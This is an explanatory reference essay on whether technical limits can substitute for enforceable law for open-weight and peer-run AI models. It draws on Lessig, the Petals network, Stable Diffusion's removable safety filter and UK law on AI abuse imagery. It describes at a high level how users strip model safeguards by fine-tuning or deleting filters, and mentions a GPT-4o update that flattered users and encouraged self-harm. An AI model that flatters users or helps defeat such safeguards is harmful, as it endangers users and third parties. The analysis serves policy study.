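# Can built-in technical limits replace enforceable rules for AI systems that have no single operator?

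## AI systems with no operator to punish: the question and its terms

Most rules for artificial intelligence work through companies. A legislature or agency sets a requirement for companies that build or run AI systems, and a regulator or court can fine a company or close its service if it does not comply. Some AI systems have no such company behind them, so no single order can change or stop them. In some cases, developers publish a trained model, and everyone who downloads it runs a separate copy. In others, a model runs across the machines of volunteers and paid strangers who share little except the software.

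One proposed answer is to build limits into the model, the software around it, the chips that run it, or the protocol that connects the machines. These limits are architectural constraints, which make an act impossible or difficult without relying on anyone to obey them. For example, a concrete barrier down the middle of a road stops drivers from crossing whether or not they know the traffic code. The idea comes from internet law, where the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in the 1990s that software regulates behaviour alongside law, and that open software is hard for governments to control.

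Can limits of this kind do the work of rules backed by penalties? A good deal depends on where the model physically sits.

### Hosted and downloaded models

A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training until the model's outputs are good enough. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two models has 116.8 billion weights and took 2.1 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips to train. Training on that scale requires a data centre, but the finished file is about 61 gibibytes and can be copied to an ordinary hard disk. It runs on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model needs only 16 gigabytes, which many home computers have.

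Running a model means passing text through its weights, which stay fixed, to get the next word or piece of a word, adding that to the text, and repeating. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the finished model a little further on new examples. It adjusts either all the weights or, more often with large models, a small added set. People fine-tune models to draft legal documents or to handle a minority language, but the same procedure can also undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. This is a form of tampering, which covers any change to a released model that makes its safeguards fail or gives it new abilities.

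Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe a scale of access that runs from models no outsider can use, through apps and programming interfaces, to models that anyone can download in full. For enforcement, one step on this scale matters far more than the rest. With a hosted model, the weights stay on machines that the provider controls, and every request travels to them. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them. (Open-weight is not the same as open source. Many developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data, and some attach a licence that restricts use.)

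*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens to a host's powers over its model when the weights are released.

| What a host can do | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Filter requests and answers with separate software | Anyone running a copy can switch the filter off |
| Monitor use for signs of abuse | Ends: requests no longer pass through the developer |
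| Check who its customers are and ban those who break its policies | Ends: nobody needs an account |
| Patch a flaw for all users at once | The developer can publish a fixed version, but users can keep the old one |
| Withdraw the model | Download sites can delist it, but existing copies still work |

Two OpenAI releases show the difference. In April 2025 the company updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI acknowledged when it released the model that if attackers fine-tune it to get past its refusals, the company can neither add protections nor revoke access.

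When an AI system has no single operator, governments also lose the ability to cut off access to it by ordering one company to act. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and responded by disabling both for all customers. The same order to the developer of an open-weight model would not affect copies that other people had already downloaded.

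Some influence over a model survives its release. Bengio and colleagues note that when sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face take a model down, casual users face a significant barrier to getting it, though motivated users can find a copy elsewhere. The weights also still reflect the developer's choices about training data and safety training. Any limit meant to stay with the model has to be in place at release and then withstand whatever users do to it.

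An open-weight model usually has many operators. Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, argues that publishing weights splits control among several parties: the developer decides on training and release, the repository on what it hosts, the product builder on which data and tools the system can reach, and the user on what to do with it. Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal, supports open weights, but his description holds whether or not one shares that view. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own servers is as easy to find and fine as one that buys access from OpenAI. Enforcement is harder when nobody can find the operator, and no operator can act for all the others.

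### A model served by strangers

A peer-run deployment divides control further. It is an AI system that people train or run on many machines with different owners, coordinated by a shared protocol. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) describes Petals, an early working example designed for people who could not afford the hardware for large models. One model it served, BLOOM, has 176 billion weights and needs more than 350 gigabytes of processor memory.

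A language model is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. Petals splits these layers among volunteers, whose machines each hold a few consecutive ones. The user's own computer holds only the parts that turn words into numbers and back, which make up less than 3% of BLOOM's weights. When the user types a question, their computer checks which volunteers are online and fast, then picks a chain of machines that together cover every layer. The numbers pass down the chain, a few kilobytes at a time, and the user's computer turns the result into the next piece of the answer. This process repeats for each piece. If a volunteer's machine drops out partway through, the user's computer finds another with the same layers, sends it a saved record of the earlier steps, and continues.

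Borzunov and colleagues built this recovery procedure to cope with unreliable home connections, but it would work just as well if a court order took one volunteer offline. Petals also has no central dispatcher for requests. *Parallax* (2025), a paper on a newer system of the same type, treats this as a weakness because it can slow the service down. Without a dispatcher, a regulator also has one fewer party to serve with an order.

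Even so, the Petals software has developers, and the paper gives the researchers' names and employers. Two further terms are needed to discuss whether rules can be enforced through such people. An addressable party is a person or body that a government can identify, order to act and penalise for refusing. An upstream party is an addressable party that supplies something a deployment depends on, such as chips, hosting, payments or protocol software. A network of anonymous volunteers may have no addressable party among its members but several upstream parties.

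### What an enforceable rule presupposes

In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (2026), Botao Hu of Oxford and Helena Rong of New York University Shanghai try to specify what goes wrong when a government applies an ordinary rule to an AI system with no single operator. They argue that every such rule relies on four conditions.

1. There is an identifiable party, a person or an organisation, whom a government can instruct, license or sanction over the system's behaviour.
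2. Someone can detect and document a breach.
3. Some government has jurisdiction over that party.
4. The party can understand the demand and respond to it, and its compliance changes what the system does.

Decentralised systems can weaken each of these. People can deploy a model under a pseudonym. They can run it inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or change, which prevents the usual monitoring for breaches. They can move to a friendlier country, as Bitcoin miners did after China banned mining in 2021. Even a party willing to comply may be unable to alter the system.

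Hu and Rong's objection also applies to licences, compulsory testing and "privacy by design" duties. These instruments act earlier than a fine does, but they rely on the same four conditions. For example, a licence needs an applicant, and a design duty needs a designer who carries it out.

Some of these conditions are less distinctive of AI than others. Offshore tax havens complicate jurisdiction and encrypted phones complicate detection, but ordinary law enforcement copes, if imperfectly. For built-in limits, it matters more whether there is anyone to address and whether addressing them has any effect. Hu and Rong name a gap for each.

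The accountability gap exists when no addressable party can be found. An example is an AI agent that someone launches under a pseudonym and that pays for its computing from its own cryptocurrency wallet.

An incapacitation gap exists when the authorities can find and punish a party, but that party cannot change or stop the system. The standard example is Tornado Cash, a service that hides the trail of cryptocurrency payments. It kept running after a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison in 2024.

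Either gap can occur without the other. If the pseudonymous agent runs on a rented server, the server's owner can switch it off without knowing who launched it. With gpt-oss-120b, regulators know where to find OpenAI, but the company cannot recall any copies of the model.

Hu and Rong hold that either gap is enough to defeat governance by ordinary rules. That seems too strong, since they cite research showing that sanctions sharply reduced the volume of transactions through Tornado Cash because the businesses around it complied. The sanctions did not stop the software, but they did affect much of what people did with it. Hu and Rong propose moving governance into the protocols on which such systems run, but they accept that institutions would still have to constrain hardware makers and protocol designers. Their remedy may therefore depend partly on enforceable rules, directed at those makers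 and designers.

### Three meanings of "substitute"

People who disagree about whether technical limits can substitute for rules are sometimes disagreeing about what the terms mean rather than about the technology.

In the most demanding sense, a technical limit replaces a rule only if it does everything the rule did and the government no longer needs to find or threaten anyone. The road barrier comes close to this for the one act it prevents.

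A weaker meaning is that the limit makes breaches rarer by making them harder. Someone with money, skill or patience can still get past it. Casper and colleagues claim no more than this for research on tamper resistance. They write that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so practical techniques can at best make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". How useful this is depends on whom the rule is meant to stop. A day of skilled work would put off most people who want a model to write abusive messages, but would hardly trouble a state intelligence service. Copying weakens the limit further, because one person who removes it can publish the altered model for everyone else to download.

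The last meaning is delay. A limit that will fail eventually may still give people time to fix vulnerable software or prepare a law. If the leading companies keep their best models hosted, behind filters and monitoring, that time lasts until anyone can download something as capable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and measured the gap on 3 December 2026 as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177.

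A limit that exists only on hosted models therefore provides a delay of about three to six months. This estimate is based on general scores, and the lag for a particular dangerous ability could be longer or shorter. Raschka points out that companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Three months is useful to a team patching a known flaw, but it is very little time for a parliament to legislate.

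### Four questions for each case

The cases that follow range from a filter in an image generator to limits in chips and rules in blockchain protocols. The same four questions apply to each case so that readers can compare them. The questions were written for this reference, not taken from Hu and Rong or any other source.

- Who can remove the limit, and at what cost? The answer may be any user with a text editor, or only a laboratory with specialist equipment.
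- Who must be compelled to install or keep it? A limit that needs nobody's obedience once it is in place may still need a chip maker or a software maintainer to put it there, and that company or person may have reasons to refuse.
- Does it stop the conduct the rule is aimed at? A limit can work exactly as designed and still miss. A filter that blocks certain words does not block the request when someone phrases it differently.
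- Can a mistake in it be corrected? A host that sets a filter too tightly can loosen it the same afternoon. Nobody can do that for weights already on a million disks, or for a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that runs as written when called, if its authors gave up the power to alter it. The permanence that protects a limit from the people it restrains also protects its errors.

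## France's request to Netscape: Lessig on why open code is hard to regulate

In the 1990s the French government reportedly asked Netscape, the American maker of one of the first popular web browsers, to weaken the encryption protecting online payments. In *The Limits in Open Code* (1999), Lessig used the request to argue that governments have less power over software that users are free to change. He developed the argument in the book *Code version 2.0* (2006). Much of his argument applies to open-weight models, but parts depend on features of ordinary software that weights lack.

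### Four forces that act on a thief

Lessig lists four forces that constrain what people do: law through the threat of punishment, social norms through disapproval, markets through price, and architecture by making an act physically harder or impossible. On the internet, the architecture is hardware and software, which he calls code. He uses "regulability" to mean how far a government can control behaviour in a given technical setting.

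Lessig uses the theft of car radios to show that a government can choose between these forces. It could raise the penalty to life in prison, or manufacturers could lock each radio electronically to one car so that a stolen radio would not work. Either might reduce thefts by the same amount, but the lock may cost less, and nobody has to serve a barbaric sentence for a petty crime. Lessig compares only law and architecture here. The market and social norms also affect a thief, who has less reason to steal if second-hand radios sell for very little or if his friends would despise him for it.

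The locked radio is an architectural constraint, but manufacturers may not fit the lock unless customers will pay for it or a government requires it. Lessig therefore pays close attention to laws that work through the other three forces. A government that wants people to wear seatbelts can fine those who don't. It can also run advertisements that make it shameful to go without a belt, subsidise insurers that charge belt-wearers less, or require carmakers to fit an ignition that stays locked until the belt is fastened.

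Lessig credits the idea that technical design regulates behaviour to Joel Reidenberg, a law professor at Fordham University, who set it out in *Lex Informatica* (1998). When the two met at a conference a few years earlier, most writers on internet law thought governments could not regulate what people did online. Reidenberg argued that the network's design already imposed rules, such as who could stay anonymous, and that people could change those rules by changing the design. Pamela Samuelson, another law professor, was warning at the time that new copyright laws would push designers to make such changes.

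### Why telephone companies comply

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, a 1994 US law, is one of Lessig's main examples of a government regulating code. Older telephone networks opened a single circuit for each call, so the police knew which wire to tap. Newer networks split a call into packets that can travel by different routes, which makes tapping much harder. Congress responded by requiring telephone companies to design their networks so that the police could still listen in. Lessig thinks the law worked well because there were few telephone companies and officials could easily check what they had built.

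Lessig makes the same point about the V-chip, which American law requires in television sets so that parents can block programmes by rating. Few viewers would risk wrecking a television to remove the chip. In both cases, he writes, "The code is regulable only because the code writers can be controlled." A company that defies the government can expect a penalty larger than any gain, so it builds what the government wants and its customers have to accept the result.

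This kind of regulation works only if there is a maker whom the government can find and punish, and if users cannot undo what the maker has done. The first condition is close to the first on Hu and Rong's list, an identifiable party whom a government can instruct or sanction.

A government can influence software a great deal by regulating only the companies that make it. American limits on exporting strong encryption held back the development of commercial software that used it, because Netscape and IBM would not sell products that broke US law. Programmers ridiculed the limits because anyone could copy encryption software across a border, and Lessig agrees that the copying went on. He expected government power over software makers to grow as companies took over the writing of software from universities and volunteers.

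### Software that users can change

The second condition fails when users can rewrite the software and want to. To explain when they would want to, Lessig distinguishes two kinds of standard. A coordinating standard makes an activity possible. An example is the rule that everyone drives on the right, and hardly anybody wants to be the only driver on the left. A regulating standard, such as a speed limit, restricts people within the activity to serve some policy, and plenty of drivers would like to go faster.

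The internet's basic protocols are coordinating standards, because a computer that ignores them cannot exchange data with the others. A limit on how much each person may store on a shared server is a regulating standard. Lessig expected the big future disputes to be about regulating standards, which governments would want to build into software whether or not users agreed.

How easily users can remove such a standard depends on the form in which they receive the software. Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read. A program called a compiler then turns it into object code, which computers can run but people can't easily read. Makers of closed software normally distribute only the object code. Open software comes with the source code and a licence to change it, so a programmer who dislikes a function can find it and remove it.

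Netscape had developed SSL, a protocol that encrypts what passes between a browser and a website, such as a credit card number. According to Lessig, the French government wanted to be able to read this traffic and asked Netscape to modify SSL. Lessig heard the story from Peter Harter, Netscape's former legal counsel, at a conference in March 1999.

Netscape could have done little, even if it had wanted to help, because SSL had become a public standard that the company did not control. Netscape had also by then handed its browser to an open-source project called Mozilla, and Lessig cared more about this second obstacle. If the company had added a French version of SSL, outside programmers could have spotted the back door, written a module without it and offered that to everyone. Users would then have chosen between the two, and few people want a browser that lets a government read their payments.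 Lessig puts this more plainly in Linux Today's *Code Is Law, An Interview With Lawrence Lessig*, where he describes users "pulling out the government module and plugging in another".

However, Netscape's encryption code was not open when Lessig wrote. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, reported that the company had to strip the encryption features from the browser code it published in 1998. Hecker (2000) reports in *Open Source Crypto and Mozilla* that Netscape released part of its security code only in January 2000, without the portions that belonged to the security company RSA. In early 1999, then, outsiders could not have edited Netscape's own SSL module and could only have written a replacement.

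Some of them had already done so. When Netscape published its code, a group of Australian developers set out to put strong encryption back into it. They planned to use SSLeay, an open encryption library. Eric Young and Tim Hudson worked on SSLeay, and many secure web servers already used it, according to OpenSSL's history of its own software (2018). LWN, a Linux news site, explained at the time that the group avoided the US export rules by working in Australia without American technical help. The group soon released Cryptozilla, a browser with full-strength SSL.

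This episode is better evidence for Lessig's claim than the French request, because the replacement happened. Netscape was a company the government could regulate, and it obeyed the export rules. The Australians were not subject to those rules and restored what Netscape had removed. They could do this quickly because a good encryption library already existed and they knew how to fit it to the browser.

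### Where control survives

Lessig qualified his argument in ways that matter for AI. He claims only that open code is harder to regulate than closed code. He accepts that if a government threatens severe enough punishments, many people will comply even though they could alter the software. Control also doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. People lock their doors although burglars can pick locks, and a thin wire fence can hold a herd of cows.

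Governments can also control what people need in order to use their software. Lessig's main example is the digital certificate, an electronic credential that verifies a fact about its holder, such as age or nationality. Suppose a state required gambling sites to admit only adults with a valid certificate. A teenager couldn't get in by modifying his browser, because the check happens at the site. Officials would only have to police the sites, which are fewer than the millions of users and usually have a business to protect. Lessig thought that if most people carried certificates, governments would gain a great deal of power over the internet even if all the software were open.

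Hardware can have a similar effect. Someone may know exactly how a chip works and still be unable to change it, which is why some proposals for governing AI focus on chips. Under "trusted computing", a computer runs only programs that an approved authority has certified. Lessig feared this would shut out open software, because an authority would hesitate to vouch for programs that anyone could alter.

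Lessig noticed another limit. When a program runs on a company's server, as hosted AI models do now, users receive only its results. Even if the company built the program from free software, the usual free-software licence does not oblige it to share the source code, because it never distributes the program. He warned that as more software moved onto servers, people would be able to change less of it.

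Openness also does little for people who cannot program, since most of them could no more rewrite an open browser than Microsoft Word. Lessig argues that openness matters because a community of developers can legally change the code and pass on the result. He expected these developers to remove a tool for spying on payments, but thought they were less likely to disable virus protection or spam filters.

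Lessig also limited his argument to applications such as browsers, excluding the internet's basic protocols. He did not object to closed software in general, and saw no reason to care whether a solitaire game was open, because governments have no interest in regulating solitaire. He valued open code because it makes it harder for a government to hide its rules inside a program, but he thought governments still had work to do online and did not want to leave them powerless.

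### File sharing and software designed to avoid the law

In 2006, Lessig predicted that file sharing would continue even if the recording industry put every file-sharing company out of business, because volunteers could maintain the open software.

In October 2010, a US federal court ordered the company behind LimeWire, a popular open source file-sharing program, to disable it. Within weeks, anonymous programmers released a modified version that the company didn't control. Volunteers also maintain open source programs for BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol, and people still use them. The forecast was right about the software, but many listeners moved to streaming services such as Spotify, which were cheap and easier to use.

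File sharing also illustrates an argument by the legal scholar Tim Wu in *When Code Isn't Law* (2003). Lessig quotes him as describing code as "an anti-regulatory mechanism", which some groups use to reduce the burden a law places on them. Wu argues that people can also design software with a particular law in mind, whereas Netscape did not open its browser to frustrate the French government.

Napster, an early file-sharing service, kept a central index of the songs its users offered, and it shut down in 2001 after a court injunction. Later networks such as Gnutella had no central index for a court to close. Designers of AI networks can make similar choices. Petals, for example, has no central dispatcher, although its designers were not trying to escape the courts. A government can hardly rely on designers who are trying to do so to install limits voluntarily.

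### From source code to model weights

An AI system has several parts that people can open or close separately. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) go beyond the comparison with open-source software and divide AI into computing power, data, source code, model weights and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question). Lessig's argument applies almost unchanged to the source code. If a filter is an ordinary program that checks a model's output, a user who has the source can find and delete it.

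Model weights are harder to fit into Lessig's scheme. They are numbers rather than code, as Hyperdimensional's *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?* points out, and even an expert cannot read them to learn how the model will behave. Lessig called code open if a knowledgeable person could see how it worked, and closed if that person had to guess or run tests. By that definition, an open-weight model is closed code that anyone can copy and change. In his examples, software that people could not read was also hard to change, but people can fine-tune an open-weight model without being able to read its weights.

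Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, gives the example of retraining a general model on Stephen Sondheim's musicals so that it writes lyrics in his style. The person retraining it does not need to know which of the model's numbers matter. People have used the same freedom to make altered versions of Meta's Llama model, including badLlama, which lacks the original's safeguards.

Several of Lessig's premises also apply to open-weight models. The developer still cannot decide what happens to other people's copies, and its position is weaker than Netscape's was because a downloaded model can run for years without an update. A browser needs regular updates as websites and security threats change, so its users keep coming back to whoever maintains it. Users can also still remove a control they dislike, although a model has no separate refusal module to take out. They have to retrain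 the model and then test whether the refusals are gone and whether anything else has broken.

Lessig's premise that users can see the control does not hold for published model weights. He imagined a Soviet official who ordered every book to include a chapter on Stalin, which readers could skip. Closed code would serve the official better, because it could slant what people saw without their noticing. Similarly, a government with influence over a developer could have a model trained to favour its account of some event, and the people who downloaded the model might never find out. Publishing weights therefore gives much less protection against hidden rules than publishing source code does.

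Outsiders also may not be able to rebuild a model. Lessig assumed that an open project makes available the knowledge needed to reproduce it. Voss reports in a blog post that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source, decided in October 2024 that weights alone do not meet that standard. Its definition also requires the code and a description of the training data detailed enough for an expert to train a comparable model.

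The community of developers remains, but access to it is uneven. *Beyond Release* (2025) points out that many researchers cannot use a very large open-weight model because they lack the computing power. A simple user interface, however, can let malicious people with few computer skills use a model.

For some kinds of misuse, what most developers do hardly matters. Someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack needs only one altered copy, whereas the replacement for a French SSL module would have made little difference unless many people adopted it. Lessig could take comfort in expecting developers to leave spam filters alone, since a few dissenters would not fill everyone's inbox. The same restraint among most developers would not protect a model's safeguards.

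Lessig's defence of imperfect control has the same problem. A government that taxes online gambling can tolerate some evasion because it cares about the total. Partial control is much less reassuring when a few people could do great damage.

A common file format for weights is a coordinating standard, and users have every reason to keep to it. A trained refusal is a regulating standard, and how many people want to remove it depends on what it blocks. Few users mind when a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, but a model that also refuses a chemistry teacher's ordinary questions gives honest people a reason to look for an altered version. A developer who wants safeguards to stay in place therefore has a practical reason to keep them narrow.

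### Lessig's warning about open weights

By 2024 Lessig was worried about open weights, although he had founded Creative Commons, which promotes free licences, and had served on the board of the Free Software Foundation. He explained his concern in *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, an interview that Transformer announced in its newsletter of 5 July 2024. He said that releasing weights was like giving away a bomb without necessarily having a way to defuse it. He thought the models of the time were unlikely to pose a significant risk, but later ones might.

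Lessig dismissed the idea that openness would make AI safer the way it had made software safer, and remarked that nobody had tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country a bomb. He did see value in open models, particularly for developing countries, where he thought they were the only way AI would become accessible.

Lessig's view of how openness works had changed less than his view of its effects. In 1999 he argued that makers lose control of software once others can change it, and he welcomed this because the control at issue was a government back door. In 2024 he was concerned about safeguards against misuse, which users can remove because they have the same freedom to change the software.

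Later in July 2024, Lessig wrote an essay for *The Economist*. Berkman Klein Center's *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar* (2024) quotes his view that for highly capable models the risk of misuse is at some point "clearly too great". According to a summary by the blogger Pedro (2024), *Should AI models be freely available by Lawrence Lessig*, he would let developers freely share source code, training data and the code that runs a model, and would significantly restrict only the weights.

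The US Commerce Department was less worried than Lessig. Its report of 30 July 2024 found too little evidence of added risk to justify restricting weights, according to R Street Institute's *Regulators are misguided in efforts to restrict open-source AI*, which also opposed restrictions. Both Lessig and the department were writing about much weaker models than those available now. By July 2026, Willison (2026), in *The Open Weight Revolution with Simon Willison*, described the open-weight Kimi K3 as matching the best proprietary models. The capable open models Lessig had in mind therefore now exist, though it is unclear whether they will prove as dangerous as he feared.

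In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, Lessig (2024) also defended SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to put safeguards on the most powerful models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, a decision Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) discussed in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*.

In the Transformer interview, Lessig also asked for technical remedies: kill switches on chips to stop dangerous models, methods that prevent users from removing a model's safeguards, and better ways of controlling AI systems. He said people might not need to worry if these existed, but none of them did yet.

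His earlier work helps show what these remedies would require. A kill switch on a chip is code fixed in hardware, so users could not simply edit it out. But a chip maker would have to build it in, and might refuse unless a government could compel it to. Safeguards that resist removal would not need cooperation from the people who download a model, but they would need developers willing to install them before release and a way to make weights as hard to change as they already are to read.

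## Stable Diffusion: a safety filter that users could switch off

In August 2022, the London company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. OpenAI's competing system, DALL·E 2, ran only on OpenAI's own computers, but anyone could download Stable Diffusion's weights and run the model at home. Stability AI attached a licence that prohibited various harmful uses. It also added a software filter to block sexual images, but users could remove it. The release was the first large test of a use restriction built into the software around an open-weight model.

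### A filter on finished pictures

Stability AI did not document the filter, but *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) explains how it worked, based on the public code. After Stable Diffusion generated an image, a second model, OpenAI's CLIP, converted it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what an image or phrase is about. The filter compared this embedding with 17 stored ones, each representing a sexual word or phrase. It measured their similarity by the cosine of the angle between them, which is closer to 1 when two embeddings point in more similar directions. If the score for any of the 17 passed a set threshold, the user saw a black square instead of the image.

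Three further embeddings represented depictions of children. When a picture came close to one of them, the filter lowered its thresholds for the other 17, so the picture was more likely to be blocked.

The filter ran after the model had generated an image. It was an ordinary, separate program that didn't change the model's weights, so anyone who ran the code could leave it out. Lessig's argument about open code fits this case almost exactly.

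The filter was also added late, only three days before the model's public release, according to Rando and colleagues. Stability AI had announced a controlled release to researchers on 10 August, and it published the model for everyone 12 days later.

The filter missed a lot even when people left it on. All 17 concepts it checked for were sexual, so it let through violent pictures, including pictures of violence against children. It also didn't stop anyone from making realistic images of real people, which OpenAI prohibited on DALL·E. And it blocked some harmless pictures. CLIP happened to place pictures of Donald Trump near one of the forbidden concepts, so when the researchers asked for a photograph of him jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter rejected 8 of 15 attempts. It rejected none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman.

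Users who ran into such an error could not look up the rule they had broken, because the developers had published the 17 concepts only as numbers. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of them exactly by trying likely words until the numbers matched. The developers said they had hidden the words to spare users explicit content. The researchers accepted this reason but thought the secrecy did more harm than good, since businesses building on the model could not tell what the filter missed, and the same technique could conceal political censorship. Users could still delete the filter without knowing which concepts it blocked.

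### Removing sexual images from the training data

Rando and colleagues thought that curating the training data would probably prevent misuse much more effectively than any filter on the output. A model trained on very few sexual images generates them badly, and this limit is not a separate component that a user can remove.

Stability AI filtered unsafe images out of the training data for version 2, which it released on 24 November 2022. The images came from LAION-5B, a list of nearly six billion captioned images on the web compiled by the German non-profit LAION. According to the model's published documentation, a classifier gave each image a probability of being unsafe, and Stability AI discarded everything above 0.1. The Verge reported at the time that Emad Mostaque, then the company's chief executive, had told users an open model could not include both children and sexual content. He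 worried that a model that has learned two concepts can combine them.

Many users were angry, both about the filtering of nudity and because version 2 interpreted written descriptions with a new component that made it harder to imitate named artists. The strict threshold had also removed many ordinary photographs of people from the training data, so the model drew people less well. On 7 December Stability AI released version 2.1, for which it had raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.98 in the last stage of training. The company said that it had listened to users and that the new setting still removed adult content, with fewer false alarms.

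Users who disliked version 2 could also stay with version 1.5, which was easier than retraining the new one. Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion, published version 1.5 in October 2022 while Stability AI was still holding it back. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down, then withdrew the request. An organisation cannot delay a release alone when another holds the same weights.

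In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the source of version 1.5's training images, included links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. The observatory recommended that sites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 unless they had safeguards. Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, but people unconnected to the company uploaded a copy to the same site.

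Data removal was therefore harder to undo than the filter, but Stability AI still loosened its threshold within two weeks, even though nobody had defeated it technically. No law required the company to keep the strict threshold, users preferred a looser one, and they could download an older model without the limit for free. A developer who wants this kind of limit to last has to include it in the first release, because later versions compete with earlier ones.

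### Abuse images made with altered models

The best figures on what followed come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity legally permitted to view child sexual abuse images to get them taken down. In its first report on AI, in October 2023, the IWF found that users had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts assessed about half of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal.

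According to IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as showing realistic child sexual abuse. That was 14% more than in 2024, as IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) adds. The number of videos rose much faster, from 13 to 3,443, and 65% of them fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the criminal videos that were not made with AI. The latest count covers the first half of 2026. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives it as 6,310 images, against 4,512 in the whole of 2025. (Those two numbers leave out videos, so they should not be set beside the 8,029.)

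These totals are a poor measure of how much harm open weights cause. The IWF acknowledges in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that they depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. They also do not separate images made with open models from those made on hosted services.

The evidence for the link to open models comes mainly from analysts' observations of what offenders write to each other. The IWF calls open-source systems "the tool of choice" for this purpose because they run on the offender's own machine with no moderation. Casper and colleagues describe modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for making synthetic abuse images, but they draw partly on earlier IWF work, so their evidence is not fully independent.

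Much of the tampering uses small add-on files, which adjust a model without replacing its weights. These files work offline on an ordinary computer and are easy to share privately. In December 2025, IWF analysts counted 202 custom models on one dark-web forum, some of which produced likenesses of identified abuse victims. They have also found free add-ons trained on pictures of a survivor who is now in her twenties.

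Some dark-web forums warn members against hosted models such as xAI's Grok Imagine, and a few ban people who try to use them for this. Members worry less about the model's filter than about the company keeping records that could be traced to them and lead to their arrest. The threat of prosecution deters them, and hosting contributes by producing evidence. An offender who runs Stable Diffusion at home leaves no such record with a company. Forum members are a careful and self-selected group, however, and other offenders may well use hosted services.

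### Model-sharing sites and payment companies

People who modify a model often want to share the result, and the popular sites for doing so belong to companies that others can pressure. Civitai, an American site backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, became one of the main places to exchange modified versions of Stable Diffusion. Many of these versions reproduced celebrities' faces, and the technology news site 404 Media repeatedly showed that people were using Civitai to make pornography of adults without their consent. 404 Media's article *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reported that the payment company Stripe was handling Civitai's payments while refusing business from the adult industry.

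Pressure from payment companies then changed the site's rules. Civitai first banned several categories of sexual content and stopped people from earning money with the likenesses of real people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It still lost its card processor, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that card payments for memberships and the site's currency were to stop on 23 May 2025. The same month, Civitai announced a ban on all models designed to depict real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new rules in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

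A similar site, Tensor.Art, soon restricted pornographic and celebrity models for the same commercial reason. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* concluded that the makers of such models were running out of easy places to host them.

Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed the models, and users organised on the chat service Discord to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that they had moved more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. The models had been easy to find on Civitai, a busy site with a built-in image generator. Moving them to an archive probably put off casual users but made little difference to committed ones.

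In Lessig's terms, these changes came mainly from the market, with the law in the background, and not from a technical limit or a court order. Card processors are upstream parties because a site that sells memberships can hardly operate without them, and one refusal affected every Civitai user at once. They are also blunt regulators, since the early bans covered some fetish content that is lawful in many countries. A person whose lawful model is removed because a card company objected has no obvious way to appeal.

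### Criminal offences for making or holding a model

British law already made it a crime to create, possess or distribute AI-generated abuse images, but not to own a model that someone had fine-tuned to produce them. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* closes that gap for England and Wales. It criminalises making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "thing" for creating such images. The word covers programs, electronic files and services, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison. A person has a defence if they did not know and had no reason to suspect what the thing was, or if someone sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

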